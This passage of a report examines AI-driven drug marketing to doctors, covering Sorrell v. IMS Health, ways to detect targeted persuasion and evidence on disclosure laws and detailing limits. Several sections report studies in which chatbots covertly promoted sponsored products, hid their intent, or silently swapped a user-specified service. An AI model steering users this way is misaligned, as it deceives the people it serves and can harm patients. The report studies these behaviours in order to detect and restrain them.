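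New Hampshire and Maine had similar laws, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether these laws restricted speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* reports that one court compared the data to beef jerky, a product that a state can regulate like any other. Another court held that selling the data was speech and struck down Vermont's law. The Supreme Court agreed with the second court, 6–3.

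The majority objected that Vermont had singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug companies. It therefore reviewed the law more strictly than an ordinary business regulation, and rejected each of Vermont's justifications:

- **Privacy.** The law did little to protect doctors' privacy, because almost anyone except marketers could still use the data.
- **Treatment decisions.** Marketing affects these decisions because doctors find it persuasive, and the fear that speech might persuade is not a lawful reason to restrict it.
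- **Costs.** Vermont could try to reduce spending by making its own case for generic drugs, but could not handicap the companies' side of the debate.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech "too persuasive" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2011). The three dissenters would have applied a less strict test and upheld the law.

The decision makes it risky for a US state to ban only drug companies from using AI to target doctors, since such a law would also single out a speaker and a message. The majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure of the data in only a few well-justified circumstances. But a law that strict might also deny the data to researchers who use it to find harmful marketing.

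### Whether truthful marketing should be protected

The case for protecting truthful commercial speech is strong in medicine, where information can save lives. In 1976, the Supreme Court helped consumers compare drug prices by ruling that Virginia could not stop pharmacists from advertising them. Doctors sometimes learn important facts from sales visits, as the studies of Seroquel and Crestor suggest. A state that pays for medicines has its own interest in which drugs doctors choose, so it is not a neutral judge of what they should hear. Limits on prescriber-level data can also block useful messages, such as a warning sent only to doctors who prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs.

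Some consumer advocates did not see *Sorrell* as a continuation of the 1976 case. The article *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, by the chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, notes that Public Citizen's lawyers represented the consumers in 1976, but the group supported the government in *Sorrell*. In the 1976 case, unlike in *Sorrell*, the people who received the advertising also paid for the drugs.

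The main reply on behalf of patients is that a message can persuade doctors without helping their patients, especially if Marquardt and Ryan are right about why doctors respond to sales visits. *Public Health and the First Amendment* argues that the Court ignored evidence on how data-driven marketing affects patient care. Not all doctors sided with the companies. The Vermont Medical Society joined AARP, which represents older Americans, and Community Catalyst in a brief supporting the law.

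The reply is strongest against the Court's claim that persuasion gives a state no reason to act, because that claim leaves out the patient. It is weaker as a defense of Vermont's law, which restricted helpful and harmful marketing alike. Because *Sorrell* protects only speech that is truthful and not misleading, a state could try to show that an AI system misled doctors through its selection of true findings. A rule against such misleading selection would be easier to defend in court than a ban on targeting, but violations would be much harder to prove case by case.

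Supporters of a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 want to ban the sale of health and location data entered into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). Such a ban could keep a chatbot company from selling the details a doctor types in about a patient. Drug companies could still buy prescriber-level data, which come from pharmacies. The chatbot company might also be able to use a doctor's questions to choose which advertisement she sees, since that would not require selling the data.

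## How targeted persuasion can be detected

A rule against misleading doctors by showing them only selected true findings is of little use unless someone can detect violations. Investigators can examine professionals' decisions, an AI assistant's answers, professionals' recollections of what they were told, or the messages themselves. Each method misses some influence, often even when the sponsor has not tried to hide it.

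### Comparing decisions before and after contact

The studies of drug promotion mostly checked whether doctors' decisions changed after contact with a company. This method requires dated records of the contacts, records of each named professional's decisions over many months, and a comparison group of similar professionals whom the sponsor contacted less or not at all. It can detect influence of any kind, but it cannot separate the effect of a message from that of a lunch or a friendship.

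Even an expensive campaign may have no detectable effect. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising* examined whether US advertising of three drugs to the public raised prescribing in Canada. It compared English-speaking provinces, where people see more American advertising, with French-speaking Quebec. The campaigns cost between $194 million and $314 million each, but prescribing rose detectably for only one drug, tegaserod. The other two campaigns may have had no effect in Canada, or one too small to detect.

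Contact records can also be incomplete. *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* notes that companies promote drugs through sponsored courses and recommendations from colleagues, which people often do not recognize as promotion. Purdue sponsored more than 20,000 pain-related programs. A doctor who attended one but never met a representative would be placed in the comparison group as someone Purdue had not influenced.

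An AI system that chooses when to contact each doctor can accidentally hide its influence from the comparison. Suppose a doctor prescribes a company's drug to 40% of her eligible patients and is about to cut this to 30% because a rival drug has come out. The system detects early signs of the change and sends her a series of messages, and she stays at 40%. The messages saved the company a quarter of her prescriptions for its drug, but her record shows no change.

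### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose investigators want to know whether a campaign raised a drug's share of prescriptions from 35% to 40%. They compare decisions by doctors who received the messages with decisions by similar doctors who did not. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of decisions needed in each group is

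*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,470. Larger effects are much easier to detect. *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary care*, a trial protocol that uses the same formula, needed only 150 patients per group to detect a fall from 40% to 25%.

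The formula treats every decision as independent, but one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of variation in decisions that comes from differences between doctors. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, researchers should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of decisions per doctor. With 50 decisions per doctor and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 5,060 decisions.

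| Decisions per doctor | Decisions needed per group | Doctors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 50 | 5,060 | 102 |
| 500 | 38,100 | 77 |

Collecting 500 decisions from each doctor instead of 50 only reduces the number of doctors needed from 102 to 77. No amount of data per doctor would bring it below about 74.

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.05 is realistic, though the right figure varies. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections* (Turner, van Driel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Australian practices differed in prescribing antibiotics for these infections. The ICC was 0.08 for all the infections together and 0.10 for acute bronchitis. Adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and practices lowered these figures to 0.02 and 0.05. With 50 decisions per doctor, a study would need 59 doctors per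 group at an ICC of 0.02 and 174 at an ICC of 0.10. These ICCs are for practices, and a single doctor's decisions may be more alike than a whole practice's. However, recording each doctor's prescribing before the campaign usually reduces the number of doctors needed.

A campaign can easily involve enough doctors for such a test. *Harmful Marketing* reports that Purdue expanded its list of targeted physicians from 33,000 to 94,000.

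Outcomes can prove that a campaign worked, but they can rarely prove that it changed a particular gatekeeper's decision. If a doctor makes 50 relevant decisions before a message and 50 after it, the share that go the campaign's way could easily rise or fall by 19 percentage points by chance, which would hide a 5-point effect. Checking many doctors one by one does not help, because about 25 of every 1,000 doctors whom nobody influenced would show a suspicious rise. Even a clear jump might be due to a new guideline or a different mix of patients. Purchasing officials decide far less often, so there is even less data on each of them.

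A large sample reduces error from chance, but not the bias that arises if the company picked doctors who were about to prescribe more anyway.

### Running an assistant with and without sponsored material

Investigators can test whether an advertisement sways an AI assistant by giving it identical cases with and without the advertisement and counting how often it recommends the sponsor's product, as Omar and colleagues did in "Ad-verse Effects". Unlike a doctor, the assistant can answer the second version without remembering the first. The test requires access to the assistant, realistic cases and the sponsored material. It can detect a shift toward the product even if every answer is medically acceptable.

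A single pair of answers, one with an ad and one without, is not enough to show that the ad changed an assistant's recommendation. If an assistant recommends a drug in 35% of runs whether or not the ad is present, then in 23% of pairs (0.35 × 0.65) it will recommend the drug only in the run with the ad. *User Beware* found large variation when it repeatedly gave AI models the same questions about drug doses for patients with kidney impairment. The recommended daily dose varied between runs by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT.

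The test should also resemble the way professionals use the assistant. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, presenting the user as a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague would, but gave laypeople simpler and more cautious recommendations. An investigator who posed as a patient could therefore miss a bias that appears only in answers to doctors.

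Ads that depend on the user can also be hard to detect, because an investigator with a new account might never see the ones a cardiologist sees. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose ads for its AI search summaries, and Microsoft uses signals from the conversation. The advertiser may not know where its ads appeared either. Both companies draw these ads from advertisers' existing campaigns, and their own systems decide where to show them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

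Outsiders can add an ad to a question and see how the answer changes, but only the company that runs a commercial assistant can remove a hidden instruction to compare the answers with and without it.

The answers without an ad may not be neutral. The models in the simulation that Wanjek described favored well-known brands without seeing any ads. Sponsors can also try to influence what an assistant finds. *Health AI Assistants*, by the consulting firm Artefact, advises drug companies to ask assistants the ten questions that patients and doctors ask most, then check whether the answers name their brand and cite their trial or a competitor's. It calls getting publications indexed the most important way to become visible. If a company succeeds, its material will affect the answers both with and without an ad, and the test will show no difference. Comparing the answers with independent guidelines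 would be more informative.

Tests in other fields have found commercial bias of this kind. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, describes a code-writing study in which seven models systematically favored certain providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had specified without telling the user. The review found only two relevant studies in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering. It appeared shortly before Omar and colleagues published their results.

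### Having professionals record what they hear

Sales visits usually leave no transcript, so researchers have asked doctors to write down what representatives said. The main study, *Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety* (Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues, 2013), randomly sampled primary care doctors in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse. It recruited 255 who normally saw representatives, excluding drug company employees and members of groups critical of drug promotion. Between May 2009 and June 2010, the doctors filled in a questionnaire about each promoted drug immediately after a visit, covering 1,692 promotions.

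Mintzes and colleagues set a low standard for "minimally adequate safety information". The representative had to mention at least one approved use, one common side effect, one serious side effect and one reason not to prescribe the drug. The representative also could not promote unapproved uses or call the drug safe without qualification. Only 1.7% of the 1,692 promotions, or about 29, met this standard.

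Representatives mentioned some kind of harm in 61% of promotions in Toulouse, 39% in Sacramento and 34% in the two Canadian cities. They mentioned serious side effects in only 5–6% of promotions at every site, although 45% of promotions were for drugs that carried the FDA's strongest safety warning. Doctors may have forgotten some of what they heard, but even if they forgot half of the mentions of serious side effects, the true rate would have been only 10–12%.

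The doctors did not seem to notice what was missing. They rated the scientific information as good or excellent in 54% of promotions and were ready to prescribe the drug 64% of the time. Asking doctors only whether they were satisfied would have revealed few problems. The study did not measure whether they later prescribed the drugs.

France has the strictest rules of the three countries, which may explain why representatives in Toulouse mentioned harm more often, but one city per country (two in Canada) is not much evidence. French representatives also made more unqualified safety claims, according to *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014), a newsletter from the Therapeutics Initiative at the University of British Columbia.

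Records of this kind can distinguish bias from ordinary error, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a drug look worse than it is. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* reviews studies of sales presentations in Finland, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and France, and reports that inaccurate statements consistently favored the promoted drug.

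Questionnaires fail to detect persuasion when professionals do not notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose one 22% of the time. Those who used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books chose one 61% of the time, but only 22% reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 41% chose a sponsored book and 15% noticed a bias. Doctors may be more alert than book buyers, but a questionnaire should still ask what the assistant said about particular risks rather than whether it seemed fair.

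Regulators could collect such reports routinely. The French journal *La Revue Prescrire* ran an anonymous network of doctors who reported on sales visits, and Therapeutics Initiative calls the network an inexpensive model. However, *Regulating Information or Allowing Deception?* (2016), based on interviews in the same three countries, found that North American regulators and drug companies considered further intervention in sales visits unfeasible and unnecessary. The feasibility objection is weaker for AI persuasion by text, because a doctor can save the conversation.

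### Comparing messages sent to different professionals

A set of messages can be misleading even if each one looks acceptable. Imagine a drug with four serious risks: falls, kidney damage, harm in pregnancy and a dangerous interaction with alcohol. A company's AI system sends doctors emails that each list all four at the bottom but discuss only one in the main text. A reviewer who reads a single email might find nothing wrong. But suppose the emails to doctors who treat mainly elderly patients discuss pregnancy 90% of the time and falls 2% of the time. If the system chose risks at random, each figure would be about 25%. The system is evidently favoring the risk that matters least to these doctors' patients.

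To find such a pattern, investigators need the messages, some information about each recipient and an independent list of the drug's risks, such as the official label. They can then check whether the messages omit important risks or contradict each other, for example by describing the same drug as "fast-acting" to one doctor and "gentle and gradual" to another. Some differences are legitimate. A pediatrician has little use for a warning about dementia, so it is more useful to compare messages sent to doctors with similar patients.

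The company may not have planned the pattern. A system that learns from prescriptions could learn that some warnings reduce sales less than others, without any employee asking it to hide a risk. Language models may also leave out risks without any commercial goal. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general texts, unlike official FDA labels, mention a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that language models reflect the pattern in the general texts. Investigators could check for this by asking the same model to write about competing drugs without a sponsor's instructions. If it omits just as many of their risks, the omissions are probably a general fault of the model, which needs a different remedy from commercial bias even though the danger to patients is the same.

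### Why detecting AI-written text is not enough

Software that detects AI-written text can at best identify what wrote a message, not whether the message is accurate or why a particular doctor received it. Suppose a company sends an accurate, balanced email about a drug to 500 of 10,000 doctors. It could choose the 500 whose patients most need the drug, or 500 who already prescribe it too often and are likely to prescribe even more. The email is the same in both cases, but only the second choice harms patients. If a human representative delivers the message, there may be no AI-written text to detect.

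The list of recipients is more revealing. If guidelines suggest the drug for about 30% of eligible patients, and the chosen doctors already prescribe it to 45%, the company is probably not trying to correct underuse. But those doctors' patients may need the drug more, and the same caveat applies to Marquardt and Ryan's benchmark.

AI-written messages can still influence people who know that AI wrote them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 participants preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. Correctly identifying an ad as AI-written lowered this preference by 21.2 percentage points, but 29.4% of participants chose the AI's ad despite knowing that AI wrote it.

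### Who holds the records

Most of the evidence is in the hands of companies that have little reason to share it.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Main obstacle to access |
|---|---|---|
| Sales visits, messages and scores used for targeting | The sponsor and its software supplier | Business secrecy |
| Prescriptions and medical claims | Pharmacies, insurers, public health programs and data companies | Patient privacy, and the price of commercial data |
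| Questions to an assistant, ads shown and hidden instructions | The company that runs the assistant | Patient or case details in the questions, and business secrecy |
| A judge's drafts and research | The judge and the court | Confidentiality of judicial deliberations |
| Losing bids and evaluators' notes | The purchasing agency | Bidders' trade secrets, and secrecy while a competition is open |

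The sponsor can often best measure its own influence, because it has the contact records and can buy prescriber-level data. The US Sunshine Act requires companies to report payments to doctors, but not what they told the doctors or why they chose them. Purdue's visit records became available only through a lawsuit.

Some of this confidentiality protects other people. A doctor's questions to an AI assistant may contain enough detail to identify a patient, and publishing a judge's research could reveal a decision before the court announces it. Researchers can sometimes work with such data if they replace names with codes and publish only totals. Mehmood and colleagues could analyze how Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT because they had built the chatbot.

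Targeting scores could be the hardest records to recover. A system that re-ranks doctors every night may overwrite the previous ranking to save space. An investigator who arrives two years later might find every email the company sent, but no record of why the system chose the doctors who received them.

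## What has worked to restrain influence on professionals

Hospitals have changed what their doctors prescribe by restricting gifts and sales visits, and visits from independent educators have also changed prescribing. Laws that require companies to disclose payments have had more mixed results. Researchers tested most of these measures on human sales representatives, and some, such as limits on gifts, would not affect an AI that persuades only through text.

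### Restricting visits and gifts at academic medical centers

The largest evaluation of limits on access covers 19 US academic medical centers that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, compared how prescribing changed after a policy began among 2,126 doctors at these centers and 24,593 similar doctors with no such policy. The data covered 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

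Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The policies lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9%, and raised the average share of unpromoted drugs by 0.84 points. Promoted drugs lost share in six of the eight classes, but their share did not change significantly among diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

Strict policies worked better. Eleven centers restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to their buildings and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these eleven, but at only one of the eight centers with weaker policies. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the centers chose their own policies, and those with strict rules may also have been pressing their doctors to use generics. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions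 with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a review of pain treatment, similarly found that restrictions significantly reduced prescribing mainly when they covered at least three categories of promotion.

Larkin told Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, that no center completely barred visits from pharmaceutical representatives. The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Prescribing changed even though representatives kept visiting, so Larkin suggested that gifts are an important part of their influence. Marquardt and Ryan's study of eight new drugs also pointed to influence unrelated to a drug's quality.

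Limits on access are easier to extend to AI than bans on lunches, which would not restrain an AI agent that doesn't offer them. A hospital could block promotional agents from its email and patient-record software, and its servers could log each attempt, whereas nobody logs conversations in a corridor. The hospital would have less control over what doctors read on their own phones.

### State disclosure laws and gift limits

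In 2009, Massachusetts began requiring public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in the state's border counties with those just across the border in four neighboring states. Prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics, according to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020).

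These figures are probably too high. Prescriptions for generics in the same classes also fell, by 25–33%, although generic manufacturers rarely pay doctors. The researchers suspect that doctors became more careful about overdiagnosis, but something unrelated to the law may also have changed in their Massachusetts sample. If an unrelated change cut all these prescriptions by 30%, a 50% fall in branded prescriptions would mean the law reduced them by only about 29% (1 − 0.50/0.70). It would also be surprising if publishing payments had several times the effect of restricting visits and gifts.

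Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied the same law using data on 5,730 doctors in five states. Branded prescriptions fell in Massachusetts relative to the other states. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a slightly smaller sample, puts the fall at about 4%. The fall began before the state released any data, so patients' reactions to the data cannot have caused it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behavior to avoid appearing biased.

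Doctors who had prescribed many branded drugs before the law accounted for most of the fall. But the doctors who accepted the most company money after the law did not change their prescribing, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Both findings could be true if some heavy prescribers stopped taking company money and others continued.

Disclosure seems to deter small payments more than large ones. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) followed 50,000 doctors and 16 diabetes brands for 29 months as the national register went online. Average monthly payments did not change significantly, but they may have risen for expensive drugs and heavy prescribers. In states that published payments, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more, according to a study by Chen and colleagues cited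 in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). Deborah Marshall and colleagues found that fewer doctors took payments under the national program but the total value stayed the same (described in Credentialing Resource Center, *Fewer physicians accepting industry payments, but payment values stay steady*).

The effects of gift bans and disclosure are hard to separate because the Massachusetts law also restricted some gifts and meals. One study in the review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* suggests that gift restrictions slow the uptake of new medicines more than disclosure does. Slower uptake can be good or bad, depending on the medicine.

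Neither kind of law would restrain an AI that offers no gifts or payments. Disclosure works partly because doctors can protect their reputation by refusing payments, and such an AI would offer none. A rule about what doctors are told would still apply. Since 2004, a French charter has required drug representatives to give doctors approved product information, but Brax and colleagues note that France's health authority found the charter ineffective and difficult to supervise. Supervision should be easier with an AI that communicates only in writing.

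### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Disclosure can even make advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students estimated the value of the coins in six jars with an adviser's help. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was high.

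The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for 147 students:

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | How far the advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

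Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. One is moral licensing, meaning that advisers may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The other is that advisers may expect the listener to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to make up for it.

The listeners did not discount the advice enough. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the task online and measured how far people's estimates were from those of unbiased experts. The average error was $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure, and $6.49 with biased advice and disclosure. Because Robertson reused the average advice from the original experiment, these results confirm that listeners fail to correct for worse advice, but they are not independent evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased.

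Later experiments were more favorable to disclosure, including three discussed in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). In one, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In another, listeners could punish bad advice, and in the third, advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Advisers sometimes gave figures outside a range they knew contained the true answer, whereas a doctor with company ties can sincerely believe the company's drug is best.

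Other experiments suggest that disclosure does not always do harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest, which fits the evidence from Massachusetts.

Professionals often ignore disclosures too. Robertson cites an experiment by Silverman and colleagues in which doctors read summaries of drug studies. Disclosing a conflict of interest did not significantly change how likely they were to prescribe the drug. Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* reports a similar result for journal reviewers, most of whom strongly believed they could correct for a disclosed conflict. In *You Owe Me*, disclosure also made little difference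 to how often buyers favored a seller who had given them a gift.

Moral licensing may matter less for an AI persuader, although the people who set its goals could still feel licensed. Even without moral licensing, a system that learns from doctors' prescriptions could learn to make stronger claims if doctors discount messages with a sponsor's label. A regulator who introduced such labels would need to compare messages from before and after to see whether the claims had become stronger.

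### Independent educators

Academic detailing borrows the drug companies' method of visiting doctors, but the visitors are trained educators who discuss the evidence and have no product to sell. In a 1983 trial with 435 doctors, Avorn and Soumerai tested visits from pharmacists against written materials. The visits significantly changed prescribing, and doctors who received more follow-up visits changed their prescribing more, according to *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings*.

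*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies from 2007 to 2022 and focused on the 36 least likely to be biased. The median effect was a change of 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction, so out of 100 patients, four more received the recommended treatment or avoided a discouraged one. An earlier review of 69 trials found an effect of about 5 points. Avorn and staff of Alosa Health, which provides academic detailing, co-wrote the 2025 review, but it reports many failures, with only 36 of the 67 prescribing outcomes improving significantly.

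Results varied widely. In Nepal, four short sessions raised the share of children with diarrhea who received the recommended treatment by 48.5 points. In Portugal, visits to 38 clinics did not significantly change prescriptions for painkillers or stomach drugs. Individual meetings succeeded on 69% of outcomes, compared with 42% for other formats. Programs that combined visits with something else, such as data on the doctor's own prescribing, succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 34% for visits alone.

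Academic detailing changes what doctors know, so it should still work against an AI that gives no gifts. Academic detailers can also argue for a cheap generic or no drug at all.

Software can already do part of this job. In a trial by Fortuna and colleagues at 14 US practices, a 45-minute class combined with computer alerts cut prescriptions for heavily marketed sleeping pills by 26% compared with usual care, and alerts alone did about as well. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* describes a study of 35,000 doctors, some of whom saw a color-coded display of which drugs the patient's insurer preferred. The display raised generic prescribing by 3.3 percentage points and saved an estimated $845,000 per 100,000 patients. In two Irish trials, visiting doctors had no detectable effect beyond that of mailing them a report on their own prescribing.

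A language model could add conversation at little cost. Suppose an educator's visit costs $200 and improves the treatment of four patients, which is $50 per patient. An AI conversation that costs $1 and works a tenth as well would improve treatment for 0.4 patients, or $2.50 per patient. These costs are invented, and the studies that Rome and colleagues reviewed predate today's chatbots. Rome and colleagues also warn that the doctors who most need information may not look for it, so a chatbot that waits for questions could miss them. Sponsors would have the same low costs and could use sales revenue to pay for more messages.

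### Training people to resist, and warning them

Teaching people how a language model works may make them harder for AI to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a tutorial in which they played the part of a model in training. Participants predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and then chose between answers based on which would earn a higher reward. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals and personalization. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

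The 274 participants, all US adults recruited online, then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated purpose, and the third recommended hotels while giving priority to "featured" ones. The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be, though the true share could be anywhere from 25% to almost 50%.

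Success rates fell for all three agents, including the one that asked for charitable donations, so the training may also make people resist good requests. Trained people who paid gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no stated purpose, which suggests some ability to tell the two apart. But trained people also rated the hotel agent as more ethical than untrained people did, although it steered them toward featured hotels. A sponsor's clinical assistant would probably resemble the hotel agent most.

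The participants were not professionals, and they met the agent soon after the training. Doctors might forget the lesson within months. Another reason for caution is that physicians in the experiment Sánchez cites still reasoned less accurately after a 20-hour course on AI.

Warnings are cheaper than training but seem weaker. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence. Cain describes an experiment that tested something closer to a warning about targeting. It asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population and gave them figures that were 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low. The figures still pulled students' answers toward them, and the warnings made no significant difference.

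A notice telling a doctor that software chose her because she seemed easy to persuade would be more personal and might work better. It could also tell her something useful if it gave the reason, such as that she already prescribes the drug more often than her colleagues.

### Proposals aimed at AI persuasion

For several proposals, the closest evidence comes from a different setting.

| Proposal | Closest test | Who took part |
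|---|---|---|
| Keep ads out of the text that a clinical assistant reads | Omar and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without a drug ad | AI models |
| Register AI contacts with officials | Laws requiring disclosure of drug company payments | Doctors |
| Limit the use of data on individual professionals | A theoretical model of a prosecutor who knows less about the judge | Nobody |
| Require a second decision-maker | Robertson's experiments with an unbiased adviser | Members of the public |
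| Give the opposing side a reply | Wu and Ye's game with two competing persuaders | Laboratory participants |

**Separating ads from answers.** If an assistant never reads an ad, the ad cannot change its answer in the way Omar and colleagues observed. But separation would not protect a doctor who sees the ad, or remove a hidden instruction to favor a sponsor. In tests on flights, the bias from such instructions nearly disappeared when the user asked the assistant to choose by price from a neutral table. If advertisers pay less for separated ads, the lost revenue could threaten free access for small clinics.

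**Registering AI contacts.** A doctor can turn down a payment, but an official cannot prevent a supplier's AI from emailing her, so a contact register would have to influence the sender. Auditors could learn little from a bare list of 10,000 contacts, but they could look for misleading patterns if the register also stored the messages and the reasons for choosing each recipient.

**Limiting personal data.** In the United States, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* makes it legally risky to deny marketers data on what each doctor prescribes while letting others use it. Such limits may also restrain AI less than they restrain sales representatives, because a company that can email every doctor for almost nothing has less need to know which ones respond. The limits would still make it harder to tailor each message, but they could also block useful safety warnings.

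**A second decision-maker.** An unbiased adviser improved people's estimates more than anything else Robertson tested. People were poor judges of when they needed one, which is a reason to make a second opinion mandatory for important decisions. Some states already require older homeowners to get independent advice before they borrow against their homes. The second person must be independent. If a sponsor's message misleads each of two officials 30% of the time, independently, it misleads both only 9% of the time. If both rely on the same biased assistant, that figure could be as high as 30%. Checking every routine prescription this way would be far too slow and expensive, so a second decision-maker makes more sense for large contracts and hospital drug lists.

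In Wu and Ye's game, two competing persuaders together revealed more than one did. Courts already let each side answer the other, but if a judge consults a chatbot privately, neither side can respond to what it told her unless she shows the conversation to both. A purchasing agency could let each bidder answer rivals' claims about its product, though this would cause delay and put trade secrets at some risk. In medicine, drug companies' claims could be answered through academic detailing, in which trained clinicians visit doctors to present independent evidence.

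### What these measures cost

Restrictions can keep useful drugs from patients. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that places that limited sales visits or regulated marketing adopted new medicines more slowly, especially in primary care. Doctors who had trained at medical schools with strict policies were also less likely to use new medicines. Some of these medicines were probably better than the old ones, while others were probably just more expensive.

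The Massachusetts law seems to have had less of this effect, since UCLA Anderson Review reports that it reduced prescriptions for older branded drugs more than for drugs new to the market. This is possibly because disclosure lets representatives keep visiting with their news, while a limit on access may not. DeJong and Dudley, in an editorial on Larkin's study quoted in Psychiatric News (2017), warn that restricting contact is risky if nothing replaces the education about new drugs that companies provide. Zarei, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, suggest pairing a ban with an up-to-date drug information system, and note that a ban could end company funding for doctors' continuing education.

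Nobody can yet weigh these drawbacks against the benefits in terms of health. Larkin's study measured prescriptions, and in NIMH's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*, a coauthor of the study called examining patients' clinical outcomes an important next step. Disclosure also hurts doctors who take no money. Genevieve Kanter, who studied the national register, says in *Trust in Physicians Declined When Industry Ties Reported* that disclosure made people skeptical of all physicians, including their own.

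In purchasing, the main danger of contact registers is that officials stop talking to suppliers. An official who fears that every conversation will be entered in one may write the requirements around the one product she already knows, and a small company with a better product may never get to describe it. Registers also burden small suppliers more, because large ones can spread the cost of compliance over many bids. An agency could reduce both problems by holding open question sessions before bidding begins, where every supplier hears the same answers, although suppliers may withhold their best ideas if rivals are listening.
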